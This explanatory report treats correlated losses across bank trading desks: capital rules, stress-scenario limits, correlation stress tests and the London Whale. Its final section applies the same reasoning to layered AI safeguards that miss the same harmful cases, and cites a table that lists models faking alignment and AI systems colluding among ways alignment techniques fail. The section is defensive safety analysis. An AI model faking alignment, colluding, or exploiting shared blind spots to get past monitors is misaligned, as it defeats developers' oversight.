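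A bank that models some desks and uses the standardised approach for others must add the two charges, with no allowance for diversification. ISDA objects that this gives banks little reason to extend their models desk by desk, because the benefit appears only once the model covers a large part of the trading business.

### Do the rules overcharge diversified banks?

ISDA and its partners argue that the rules hit large international banks hardest because those banks have the most diversification to lose. *Loss of diversification benefits ‘will drive higher FRTB charges’*, a news report on an independent study, supports part of this argument. FRTB is the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, the Basel Committee project that produced the present standard. The researchers found that lost diversification would contribute significantly to higher charges, which might also be making banks reluctant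 to use their own models.

US regulators proposed a version of the rules in March 2026. In a joint response with two other trade bodies, ISDA (2026) reported estimates from the eight largest and most connected American banks. The banks estimated that their market-risk capital would rise by 89% over the present US standardised approach if they used the new standardised approach for everything, and by 30% if they also used models where they now have approval.

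ISDA wants regulators to replace the plain sum of risk classes in the standardised approach with a correlation of 0.5 between classes. If the usual square-root formula is used, five classes of 20 each would total 77.5 instead of 100, close to the 75 that the half weight gives in the internal-model rule. ISDA's *US Basel III Endgame* (2026) estimates that the change would cut the eight banks' risk-weighted assets, the figure from which regulators calculate required capital, by $92bn. At the basic requirement of 8%, that is $7.4bn of capital, compared with the banks' common equity of about $1,025bn.

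Lost diversification explains only part of the increase. ISDA's five proposed changes to the standardised approach would together cut risk-weighted assets by $200bn and reduce the increase from 89% to 44%. On those figures, the change in correlation accounts for about 21 of the 89 percentage points. In the case with models, it accounts for about five of the 30. Changes to the charge for defaults, which makes up about half of the new market-risk capital, would reduce the increase slightly more than the correlation change in the first case and much more in the second. A correlation of 0.5 would restore only part of the diversification in the banks' own models, so the full effect of lost diversification is larger than these figures suggest. The estimates come from banks that would benefit from lower charges.

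European evidence is mixed too. ISDA and its partners surveyed 31 banks and identified 14 that would face higher capital charges under the new rules, based on public disclosures that not every bank had made. Some of the others would face lower charges and opposed delaying the rules further.

Regulators limit the diversification a bank can count mainly because the correlations in its model may not hold in a crisis. The Basel Committee raised this concern when it consulted on the new rules after 2008, and it still requires banks to calculate ES from a period that captures stressed correlations. The Committee doesn't explain in its standard why the weight on the diversified figure is one half instead of, say, three quarters.

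In Jorion's data on American banks before the crisis, a bank's separate trading risks added up to 174% of its actual trading risk on average, so giving half the weight to the plain sum would have raised an average bank's charge by 37%. In the earlier comparison of correlation and volatility, a rise in the correlation between businesses from 0.11 to 0.37 raised the correct VaR by 26%. By this rough measure, the half weight would have covered that increase even if the bank had used correlations from calm years.

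Under the present standard, the bank already uses correlations from a stressed year, so the half weight partly counts the same risk twice. This supports the banks' complaint, at least if the next crisis resembles the last one. But risk classes may move together differently in the next crisis than they did in that year. If each class's ES in the five-class example is correct, the bank's total ES could reach 100 but not exceed it. If it did reach 100, a charge of 75 would be too low by a quarter, and a charge of 50 would be too low by half.

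### Adoption by late 2026

The Basel Committee's standard nominally took effect on 1 January 2023, but the new internal-model rule was not yet in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom at the start of December 2026.

In the United States, the *Regulatory Capital Rule* was still a proposal, issued by the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators. The Federal Reserve's fact sheet (2026) said the proposal would replace VaR with a measure based on expected shortfall, which "better accounts for tail risk", and add a standardised approach as a fallback. Reuters reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026).

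The European Union had twice postponed its market-risk rules, most recently to 1 January 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* describes temporary changes that the European Commission adopted in 2026 to run for three years from that date. They include a multiplier to offset the increase in capital requirements for banks that would otherwise lose out. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had up to six months to object. If the changes take effect as planned, losing diversification credit under the new formula may add little to a bank's total capital requirement until 2030.

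The Commission is also working on permanent changes, partly to keep European banks competitive with American ones (Wilkes, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, 2026). In December, Wilkes reported that dealers wanted those changes to include a new correlation parameter for diversification across asset classes, much like ISDA's request in the United States (*EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, 2026).

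The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, planned in its *Internal model approach* (2023) to adopt the Basel Committee's expected-shortfall model. According to *The Basel endgame*, an article by the risk-software company ActiveViam, the PRA has since finalised its wider package of rules for January 2027 but deferred the internal-model part to January 2028. Under the PRA's plan for 2027, as ISDA described it in January 2026, banks could keep using their existing model approvals, so stressed VaR would continue to set part of their capital that year.

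## Can limits based on stress scenarios contain losses that arrive together?

A stress-loss limit caps the loss that a desk or a whole bank would suffer in a specified severe scenario, such as a 30% fall in share prices. It can contain losses that hit many desks at once, as long as the scenario resembles what actually happens. The bank doesn't have to estimate how the desks' losses are correlated, because it calculates every desk's loss from the same price changes.

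To apply the limit, the bank chooses a scenario and specifies how far every share price, interest rate, exchange rate and credit spread moves in it. It reprices every position at the new levels and adds up the gains and losses, for each desk and then for the firm. It compares these totals with the caps, and cuts or hedges positions where a loss exceeds its cap.

With n desks, the firm's loss in scenario s is

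L(s) = L₁(s) + L₂(s) + … + Lₙ(s)

This sum is exact, whatever the desks trade and however their losses are distributed. The desks' VaRs don't add up this way because one desk's worst days may be harmless for another.

### Three desks and two scenarios

Suppose a bank has three desks and tests them against a recession, in which investors buy government bonds for safety, and an inflation shock, in which interest rates rise sharply.

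| Desk | Recession | Inflation shock | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | −$60m | −$20m | −$60m |
| Corporate bonds | −$40m | −$15m | −$40m |
| Government bonds | +$30m | −$50m | −$50m |
| Whole firm | −$70m | −$85m | −$85m |

The firm loses more in the inflation shock than in the other scenario, although this is true of only one desk. Adding up each desk's worst loss gives $150m, but the firm loses less than that in both scenarios.

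If the firm-wide stress limit is $100m, the bank could give each desk a single cap on its worst loss and make the caps add up to $100m. The firm could then never lose more than $100m in either scenario. But the desks would have to cut their positions by a third on average. If every desk cut by a third, the firm's largest loss would be only $57m, leaving $43m of the limit unused.

The bank could instead give each desk a separate cap for each scenario. If it ignores the government bond desk's gain, caps equal to the losses in the table add up to $100m in the recession and $85m in the inflation shock. No desk has to cut anything, and each can check its own caps without knowing what the others hold. The drawback is that thirty desks and twenty scenarios would need 600 caps.

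Counting the $30m gain would let the other two desks lose a combined $130m in a recession. If the government bond desk then sold its bonds, the firm could lose the full $130m and breach its firm-wide limit while the other desks stayed within their caps.

### The dependence inside a scenario

The bank doesn't estimate correlations between desks, but when it chooses a scenario it still assumes which prices move together. A scenario in which all shares fall by 20% would show almost no loss for a market-neutral desk like those of August 2007. The desk in the earlier example, with a VaR of $10m and $827m of shares on each side, would have lost $57m in three days that month if it had held its positions. To find this loss in advance, the bank would have needed a scenario in which the shares that quantitative funds had bought fell and those they had sold short rose.

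Past crises would not have supplied a suitable stress scenario. Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy made money on most days in August and September 1998, so a bank that replayed that crisis could have concluded that a desk running the strategy was a useful hedge.

### Stressing the correlations

A bank can stress the correlations in its VaR model instead of choosing price changes. *An investigation of hypothetical variance-covariance matrix stress-testing* (Rayer, 2016) classifies such changes to the variance-covariance matrix as an "artificial" stress test, as opposed to one based on historical data.

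Changing correlations one at a time can produce a matrix that no set of desks could have. Suppose three desks each have a VaR of $10m and all their correlations are 0.2. A risk manager raises the first desk's correlation with each of the other two to 0.9 but leaves their correlation with each other at 0.2. This is impossible, because two desks that both have a correlation of 0.9 with the first must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. The square-root formula fails if the first desk reverses its positions, which turns its correlations into −0.9. The sum under the root is then 300 + 200 × (−0.9 − 0.9 + 0.2), or −20, which has no real square root.

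Blending the whole matrix with one filled with ones avoids the problem:

stressed matrix = (1 − k) × original matrix + k × matrix of ones

Here k runs from 0 for no stress to 1 for complete correlation. The formula always gives a valid result, because the sum under the square root is a weighted average of two sums that can't be negative. For the ten desks with a correlation of 0.2, setting k to 0.5 raises the correlation to 0.6 and the firm's VaR from $52.9m to $80m. To keep the stressed VaR within the $53m firm-wide limit, the bank would have to cut each desk's limit from $10m to $6.6m.

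The blend is a severe test when the matrix describes the desks' profits and losses. If the matrix describes asset prices instead, higher correlations make hedges look safer, so the capital rules also include a low-correlation scenario. To test a hedge, the bank should blend towards a matrix with zeros between different assets. Suppose a desk has bought one asset and sold another short, each position has a VaR of $10m, and the prices have a correlation of 0.8. Blending halfway towards zero lowers the correlation to 0.4 and raises the desk's VaR from $6.3m to $11m.

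### Estimating correlation on hectic days

The value of k is a guess. Kim and Finger (2000), in *A stress test to incorporate correlation breakdown*, tried to estimate crisis correlations from data. They assumed that returns come from one normal distribution on most days and from another, with higher volatility and its own correlation, on rarer "hectic" days.

The user then chooses a shock to a "core" asset, such as a share index, and the model supplies the expected loss on the "peripheral" assets. For normally distributed returns, the expected move in a peripheral asset y, given a move in the core asset x, is

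expected move in y = ρ × (σ_y / σ_x) × move in x

where σ_x and σ_y are the two volatilities. Suppose shares have a daily volatility of 1% on quiet days and 3% on hectic ones, corporate bonds have half the volatility of shares on both, and the correlation between them is 0.3 on quiet days and 0.7 on hectic ones. If shares fall by 10%, the quiet-day figures imply a fall of 1.5% in the bonds and the hectic-day figures imply 3.5%. On a $1bn bond holding, the expected loss rises from $15m to $35m.

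The model uses the size of a fall to estimate how likely the day is to be hectic, so no one has to label the days. If 5% of days are hectic in this example, a 3% fall in shares is about as likely to come from a hectic day as from an ordinary one, while a 5% fall almost certainly comes from a hectic day. A bank would still have few hectic days from which to estimate the correlation.

A higher correlation doesn't always mean a larger stress loss. In the earlier example of two share indices, a fivefold rise in x's variance raised the correlation from 0.5 to 0.79, even though y responded to x exactly as before. The formula gives an expected fall of 5% in y for a 10% fall in x in both cases, because the ratio of y's volatility to x's falls as the correlation rises. A bank that combined the crisis correlation with volatilities from calm days would get 7.9% and overstate the loss. In *Much ado about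 correlation*, Finger (2007) asked whether worries about unstable correlations had gone too far, and urged risk managers to separate correlations that change from those that are fixed but hard to estimate.

### A hedge that came apart

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office in London lost about $6.2bn on credit derivatives in 2012, a case known as the London Whale. *A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress testing* (Packham and Woebbeking, 2018) attributes part of the loss to falling correlations between positions that were supposed to hedge each other.

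The portfolio contained contracts on credit default swap indices, some selling protection against defaults and others buying it. In late 2011 the bank's managers wanted to reduce its risk, but the traders estimated that closing positions could cost up to $590m, so they added offsetting positions instead. By 23 March 2012, when a senior executive ordered them to stop trading, the portfolio's net face value was about $157bn, 260% higher than in September.

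The office already had a stress measure, the profit or loss if all credit spreads widened by 10% at once, and the traders balanced their positions to keep that figure low. But a scenario in which all spreads widen by the same percentage doesn't capture the risk that a hedge will fail. Suppose one position loses $500m when spreads widen by 10% and another gains $500m. The measured loss is zero, but if spreads widen by 10% on the first and only 8% on the second, the portfolio loses $100m.

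Packham and Woebbeking's method changes correlations through the characteristics that distinguish one contract from another. The correlation between contracts i and j is

cᵢⱼ = exp( −( β₁ × dᵢⱼ¹ + β₂ × dᵢⱼ² + … ) )

Each d measures how far the two contracts differ in one characteristic, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each β measures the strength of that characteristic's effect. The London Whale example uses five characteristics: region, credit quality, maturity, index series, and whether the contract covered the whole index or a tranche. The estimated β for region was 0.35, so an American and a European contract that were otherwise identical would have a correlation of 0.70. Raising that β to 0.60 lowers this correlation to 0.55 and also lowers every other correlation between the two regions. The matrix remains a valid correlation matrix for any β of zero or more.

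They then searched for the combination of βs that would raise VaR most. They excluded far-fetched combinations using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a set of values is, given how much each value has varied in the past and how the values have moved together. The table gives the portfolio's one-day 99% VaR. The last column shows the result when volatility is also stressed, compared with a base VaR of $355m, calculated with fatter tails.

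| Scenarios allowed in the search | VaR with stressed correlations | Increase | Increase with volatility stressed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present correlations only | $339m | – | – |
| Within the 95% range | $376m | 11% | 44% |
| Within the 99% range | $381m | 12% | 74% |
| Within the 99.9% range | $387m | 14% | 120% |
| Any correlations the model can produce | $621m | 83% | 253% |

Within the 99% range, stressed volatility adds much more than stressed correlation. The 99% range is also mild for a stress test, because Packham and Woebbeking expect correlations at least that bad two or three times a year.

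The unrestricted search came closer to what went wrong. Its main driver was a loss of correlation between different series of the same index, a characteristic whose estimated β was only 0.05. Packham and Woebbeking cite work by Cont and Wagalath showing that the correlation between the ninth and tenth series of an American index broke down immediately after the trading halt. Cont and Wagalath attribute the breakdown to JPMorgan's own sales. The bank had sold protection on about half of the market in one ten-year contract on the ninth series, and past correlations could not have reflected the effect of unwinding such a position.

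Packham and Woebbeking argue that a correlation stress test would have allowed JPMorgan to assess the risk more appropriately. The test would have identified the weak point, but it would not have predicted the $6.2bn loss, which built up over months in a market the bank itself was moving. Their starting VaR of $339m was already about twice the figure JPMorgan had reported, so some of the error was unrelated to stress.

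### What supervisors found in 2008 and 2009

Many large banks ran stress tests before the financial crisis, but few tests were severe enough or covered the whole firm. According to the Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009), scenarios that banks called severe typically produced losses of no more than one quarter's earnings. Banks tended to assume mild, short shocks and to underestimate the correlations between positions, types of risk and markets.

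Banks often ran separate stress tests for each business or type of risk, so they could not see exposures across the bank that would lose money together. The Basel Committee gives the example of retail lenders who were cutting back on American subprime mortgages while traders at the same bank remained optimistic about securities backed by those mortgages. A firm-wide test could have brought the two groups together.

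A stress test could also repeat the assumptions in the bank's VaR. In its first review, the Senior Supervisors Group found that several firms with losses had calibrated their stress tests and VaR to the same historical prices, so the tests "provided no new information". Some had used the price history of AAA corporate bonds for super senior CDOs, as UBS did in its VaR. One firm assumed a short shock because it expected to reduce its positions quickly, but that expectation turned out to be unrealistic.

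Managers were also reluctant to accept severe scenarios. Risk managers told the Senior Supervisors Group that senior managers and the businesses found larger shocks less plausible. Firms with smaller losses had used scenario analysis more and had measures that assumed different correlations in calm and stressed markets. But the supervisors already knew how each firm had fared when they judged its methods, so hindsight may have made the successful firms' tests look better.

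After the first losses, some firms revised their stress tests to include larger moves in credit spreads and less benefit from diversification. But in its second review, in October 2009, the Senior Supervisors Group found that most firms still had no regular and robust test of the whole firm. Only seven of twenty large firms considered themselves fully in line with recommendations on the range of scenarios. The most common tests replayed extreme historical events because managers found those credible, so the crisis had made severe scenarios easier to defend mainly when they had already happened.

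The Basel Committee's *Stress testing principles* (2018) replaced the 2009 guidance and describe stress testing as a critical element of risk management.

### Reverse stress tests

A reverse stress test starts from a loss that would ruin the bank, or force it to close a business, and looks for events that could cause it. In 2009 the Senior Supervisors Group found only two firms that ran one. The main advantage of starting from the loss is that managers can't reject it as too large and can only argue about whether its causes are possible.

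One way to search is to ask the bank's risk model for the most likely route to a given loss. If the desks' results are normally distributed with an average of zero, each desk's share of the firm's loss is

share of desk i = Σⱼ VaRᵢ × VaRⱼ × ρᵢⱼ / (VaR of the firm)²

Suppose a bank's share desk has a VaR of $20m, and its corporate bond and government bond desks have a VaR of $10m each. Shares have a correlation of 0.5 with corporate bonds and −0.3 with government bonds, and the two kinds of bonds are uncorrelated. The most likely way for the bank to lose $100m is for shares to lose $65m, corporate bonds $29m and government bonds $6m, even though the bank counts government bonds as a hedge.

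This search depends on the model's correlations and volatilities, so it can miss the dangers the model misses. A position with almost no VaR will have almost no share of the loss. A cruder search ignores probabilities, lists the largest positions by face value and calculates how far each would have to fall to cause a given loss. UBS's $50bn of super senior CDOs needed to fall by only 10% to lose $5bn, although the bank's models assigned them almost no risk. To act on that result, the bank would still have had to take such a fall seriously.

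Packham and Woebbeking (2023) extended their correlation method to reverse stress tests and linked correlations to observable risk factors. A bank could use such a method to find which changes in correlation would make its hedges cause a ruinous loss. To limit the danger, it would then have to add that scenario to its regular tests and set a cap for it.

### The Federal Reserve's market shock

American banks with large trading operations must also calculate their losses in a scenario that the Federal Reserve designs. This "global market shock" is part of the annual stress test and mainly affects trading positions. The losses help determine the size of the stress capital buffer, which is capital that a large bank must hold above the minimum.

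Banks with substantial trading or custodial operations must also assume that their largest counterparty unexpectedly defaults during an acute market shock (Federal Reserve, 2026). This requirement covers simultaneous losses on the bank's positions and on a firm that owes it money, which a correlation between desks would miss.

The Federal Reserve published its proposed 2026 stress test scenarios in October 2025 and invited comments. It received five, according to its *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026). Its *2026 Final Supervisory Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) reduced the shocks to certain commodities and to agency pass-through securities, which pass payments from pools of mortgages to investors. The Federal Reserve said the changes would make shocks to similar exposures more consistent and the scenario more plausible.

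Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) reported that the Fed's board voted in February to keep the existing stress capital buffers until 2027 while it overhauls the test. A large loss in the 2026 market shock would therefore not immediately raise a bank's buffer.

The Federal Reserve's web page *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026* provides the complete list of shocks, along with documents describing the model behind them. Outsiders can use these to check whether the shocks are consistent, but a bank that knows the shocks in advance can also look for trades that lose little in the published scenario and a great deal in a slightly different one. The London Whale portfolio shows how large a position can become when its risks offset each other in the one scenario that traders watch. A bank's own limits should therefore include scenarios that its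 traders can't predict in detail.

### Limits without probabilities

Packham and Woebbeking point out that the probability of a historical or hypothetical scenario is typically unknown. In the three-desk example, the bank can't say whether a loss of $70m in a recession is more likely than a loss of $85m in an inflation shock. It also can't check its scenarios by counting exceptions, as it can with VaR. Past data may not resolve a disagreement between risk managers about a scenario.

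A bank can cap its losses in a stress scenario without estimating the scenario's probability if it has decided that it must survive that scenario. Adding a probability can even make the test less useful. In the London Whale case, the search was limited to correlations that looked plausible from past data, so it found an increase in VaR of at most 14%. The bank's own sales then changed those correlations.

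A bank might try to make up for the missing probabilities by testing every combination of shocks. With ten risk factors that can each rise or fall, there are 1,024 combinations. If each of ten desks depends on a different factor, all ten lose in one of these combinations, and the firm's worst loss equals the sum of the desks' worst losses. This is the same as assuming no diversification. To use more of its capacity, the bank has to leave out some combinations, and it might leave out one that later occurs.

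### How much capacity stays idle?

A stress limit can waste less capacity than a strict limit on each desk, because it lets gains on some desks offset losses on others within a scenario. For example, the VaR limits of the thirty traders in the simulation by Dresel and colleagues add up to €5.04m. Suppose the bank tests a market fall and a market rise, and caps the division's loss at €3m in each. In the fall, every trader who has bought loses their full VaR and every trader who has sold short gains the same amount. In the rise, the reverse happens.

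If the thirty limits are equal in size, up to 23 traders can be on the same side before the division reaches the cap. When each trader picks a direction at random, 24 or more are on the same side about once in 700 days, so the cap would almost never constrain the traders unless they herded. If the bank multiplied every personal limit by 2.5, positions could exceed the cap whenever 19 or more traders were on the same side, which happens on one day in five if they choose at random. Someone would then have to decide which traders must cut their positions, much as the treasurer did in the original simulation.

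A stress limit can also reduce the forced selling that a VaR limit causes when volatility rises. The Senior Supervisors Group describes scenario analysis as an "unconditional" measure, which reacts less to short-term changes in market risk. If the scenario stays the same, a desk's stress loss doesn't rise just because the past week was turbulent. In the August 2007 example, if the scenario was fixed and the cap allowed the desk's original positions, the desk could have held them and lost $7.7m over the four days, instead of $21.5m under the VaR limit. But it would have been down $57m by Thursday night, and more if the selling had continued, so the bank would have needed enough capital and cash to keep holding the positions.

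## Do layered AI safeguards fail together?

Developers of AI systems often use several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. A developer might train a model to refuse harmful requests, screen each request with a separate program, and use another model to check the answers. Harm then gets through only if every safeguard misses it. As with trading desks, the benefit of having several depends on how often they fail together. A developer who multiplies the safeguards' miss rates to estimate how often harm gets through is assuming that they fail independently.

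Engineers call layering safeguards defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind cites it as a way to prevent misuse.

Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful cases. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of cases. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss 5.5%. The general formula is

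joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates and ρ is the correlation, counting each miss as 1 and each catch as 0.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 0.21% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding the second safeguard still removes nearly half of the misses. But a developer who assumed independence would underestimate how often both safeguards miss, and by a larger factor when the safeguards are better. The true rate would be 5.5 times the expected one if each safeguard misses 10%, and about 50 times if each misses 1%.

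Assuming independence can mislead a developer much more than a bank. Ten equal, uncorrelated desks have a combined VaR of about a third of the sum of their separate VaRs. In an example by Dung and Mai, ten safety techniques each fail with a probability of 10%. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if they are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

### Common causes

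Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail for the same reason. For example, two backup pumps protect a reactor poorly if the same flood can stop both. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in their lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, that such failures can defeat redundancy, and that the nuclear industry has led the way in developing methods to analyse them since the 1970s.

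The simplest method is the beta-factor model. It attributes a share β of each component's failures to a common cause and treats the rest as independent. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual, says the model assumes that all the components in a group fail when the common cause occurs. If each of n components fails with probability p, then approximately

P(all n fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

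PTC's version leaves out the last term, which covers independent failures that happen to coincide.

If p and β are both 10%, two components fail together 1.8% of the time, three 1.1% and ten 1.0%. Adding components can't bring the joint failure rate below βp, which is 1% here. Adding positively correlated desks had a similarly limited benefit. The beta-factor model is crude, because a real shared cause might disable three safeguards and spare a fourth.

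### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, different people write versions of the same program, the versions run in parallel, and the majority decides the output. Software engineers hoped that the versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and admitted only programs that passed 200 random tests. They then ran all the programs on a million random tests and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

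Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right output on more than 99.9% of tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. The published test statistic implies that independent programs would have done so only about 126 times. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer works with limited precision. At least two programs missed one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification.

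Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson complained of inaccurate statements about their work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested only one small program, and had originally concluded that several versions might still be better than one, though less reliable than if their failures were independent.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. It used 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked each for the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entrance tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with an expected 115. Many made the same geometric error, using the circle that passes through three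 points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. A single program failed an average of 387 of the million tests, and a group of three failed an average of 131, about two thirds fewer. The published failure rates imply that a group of three would have averaged only about 0.3 failures if the programs had failed independently.

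More than two thirds of the groups never failed. The rest failed about 416 tests on average, and none failed more than 419, whereas the worst single program failed 10,469. Voting removed the effect of one unusually bad program but could not correct a mistake that most of the group shared.

### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models often share errors even when different companies made them. This matters to a developer who might use models from several companies as safeguards, hoping they have different weaknesses. On Helm, a public leaderboard with results for 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was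 42%, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models had more highly correlated errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for whether models came from the same company or were similar in size.

The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often they fail together. If a safeguard can only flag a case or let it pass, two safeguards that miss the same case have made the same mistake, and the developer needs to know how often that happens. The comparison with random picking also exaggerates the models' similarity if one wrong answer is much more plausible than the others.

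Agreement on wrong answers matters more directly when one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the correlation between judges' errors, which is closer to what the two-safeguard formula uses. The judges chose the better of two answers. The average correlation between leading models from different companies, drawn from the GPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini families, was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download, was only 0.07.

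If two safeguards each missed 10% of cases, both would miss 4.8% of cases at a correlation of 0.42 and 1.6% at 0.07. A less accurate safeguard can therefore be the better addition. Adding one that misses 30% of cases but has a correlation of 0.07 with the existing safeguard would give a joint miss rate of 4.0%, rather than 4.8%. This advantage applies when any single safeguard can block a case, but in a majority vote, weak judges can outvote a good one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that greater independence did not always give the most accurate vote.

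A vote among many models can do worse than the best of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Asking the same model repeatedly does not provide an independent check. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers from GPT-4.1, each set responding to a single difficult science question. When at least 80% of the answers in a set agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In an exploratory comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, OpenAI and Anthropic models also shared some confident errors more often than chance would explain, at least for the two smaller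 model sizes.

Some measured correlations are partly artefacts, much like the market correlations that rise with volatility. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three now-old models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 events. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that they behave almost like a single forecaster. But each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), so the same outcome enters every model's error. Two forecasters who picked probabilities at random for events that happen half the time would have an error correlation of 0.75.

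All three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

The format of a test can also create patterns in models' errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that, apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern shared across 24 models was a preference for particular answer letters. One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, accounted for most of it. After Ali corrected for the preference, only a marginal pattern remained.

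In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, GPT-4o-mini and versions of Grok and Granite, on ten sets of questions. The models shared wrong answers more often than expected by chance, even after allowing for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. This excess was about half as large when models' written answers to unrelated questions had little structure in common. A developer could use such a comparison to choose promising combinations of models, but would still have to test how often they miss the same cases.

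### Why shared difficulty still counts

Safeguards may fail together because some cases are hard for all of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that much of the association between safeguards' failures disappeared after they controlled for case difficulty, though less of it disappeared on a second model.

This doesn't make the joint failures any less frequent. Suppose one harmful case in ten is hard, and each of two safeguards misses 73% of hard cases and 3% of the others, or 10% overall. Suppose also that their misses are independent among cases of the same difficulty. Both safeguards then miss 53% of the hard cases and 0.09% of the others, which is 5.4% of all harmful cases. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give 1%, less than a fifth of that.

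The software researchers Eckhardt and Lee worked out the general rule, which Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies to AI systems that write and check software:

P(both miss) = E[b(x)] × E[t(x)] + Cov(b(x), t(x))

Here b(x) and t(x) are the two safeguards' probabilities of missing case x, E is the average over all cases, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if both safeguards tend to be more likely to miss the same cases. In the example, the first term is 1% and the covariance adds 4.4 percentage points.

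Hard cases are a shared cause of failure for AI safeguards, as turbulent days were for the trading desks. Knowing the cause doesn't lower the combined risk, but it helps in looking for a remedy.

A developer can reduce joint failures by combining safeguards that find different cases hard. Suppose each of two safeguards misses 73% of a different tenth of cases and 3% of the rest. Each still misses 10% overall, but both miss only about 0.5% of cases, half the 1% expected if their failures were independent. The second safeguard works like a hedge, catching many of the cases the first misses, much as a hedge makes money on days when the main position loses it.

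Buying safeguards from different companies may not make them independent because, as Ghanem points out, the companies' models may have learned from much of the same public data. Checks that work differently, such as mathematical proofs or programs that apply fixed rules, can be more independent for the kinds of fault they cover. Ghanem acknowledges that no one has yet directly measured whether AI systems that write, defend and test software all fail together.

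### Training methods with the same weaknesses

Safeguards can also share weaknesses that no test has revealed. Dung and Mai looked for these by comparing seven alignment techniques, which are meant to make AI systems behave as people intend.

In the most widely used technique, people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the answers they prefer. A variant uses ratings from another AI system. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker systems, and the results are used to train a stronger system. Representation engineering adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals.

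Dung and Mai then considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail.

| Condition | Techniques that Dung and Mai mark as vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over safely to new situations | All except Scientist AI |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in their development | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong training, representation engineering |
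| Training on one narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI ratings, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |

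AI ratings and weak-to-strong training have the same six weaknesses, and human ratings have five of them. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on these three methods, which are cheap and fit easily into current training, is high-risk. They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because the two share only one marked weakness. It isn't yet clear whether debate works in practice or whether it can be combined with representation engineering.

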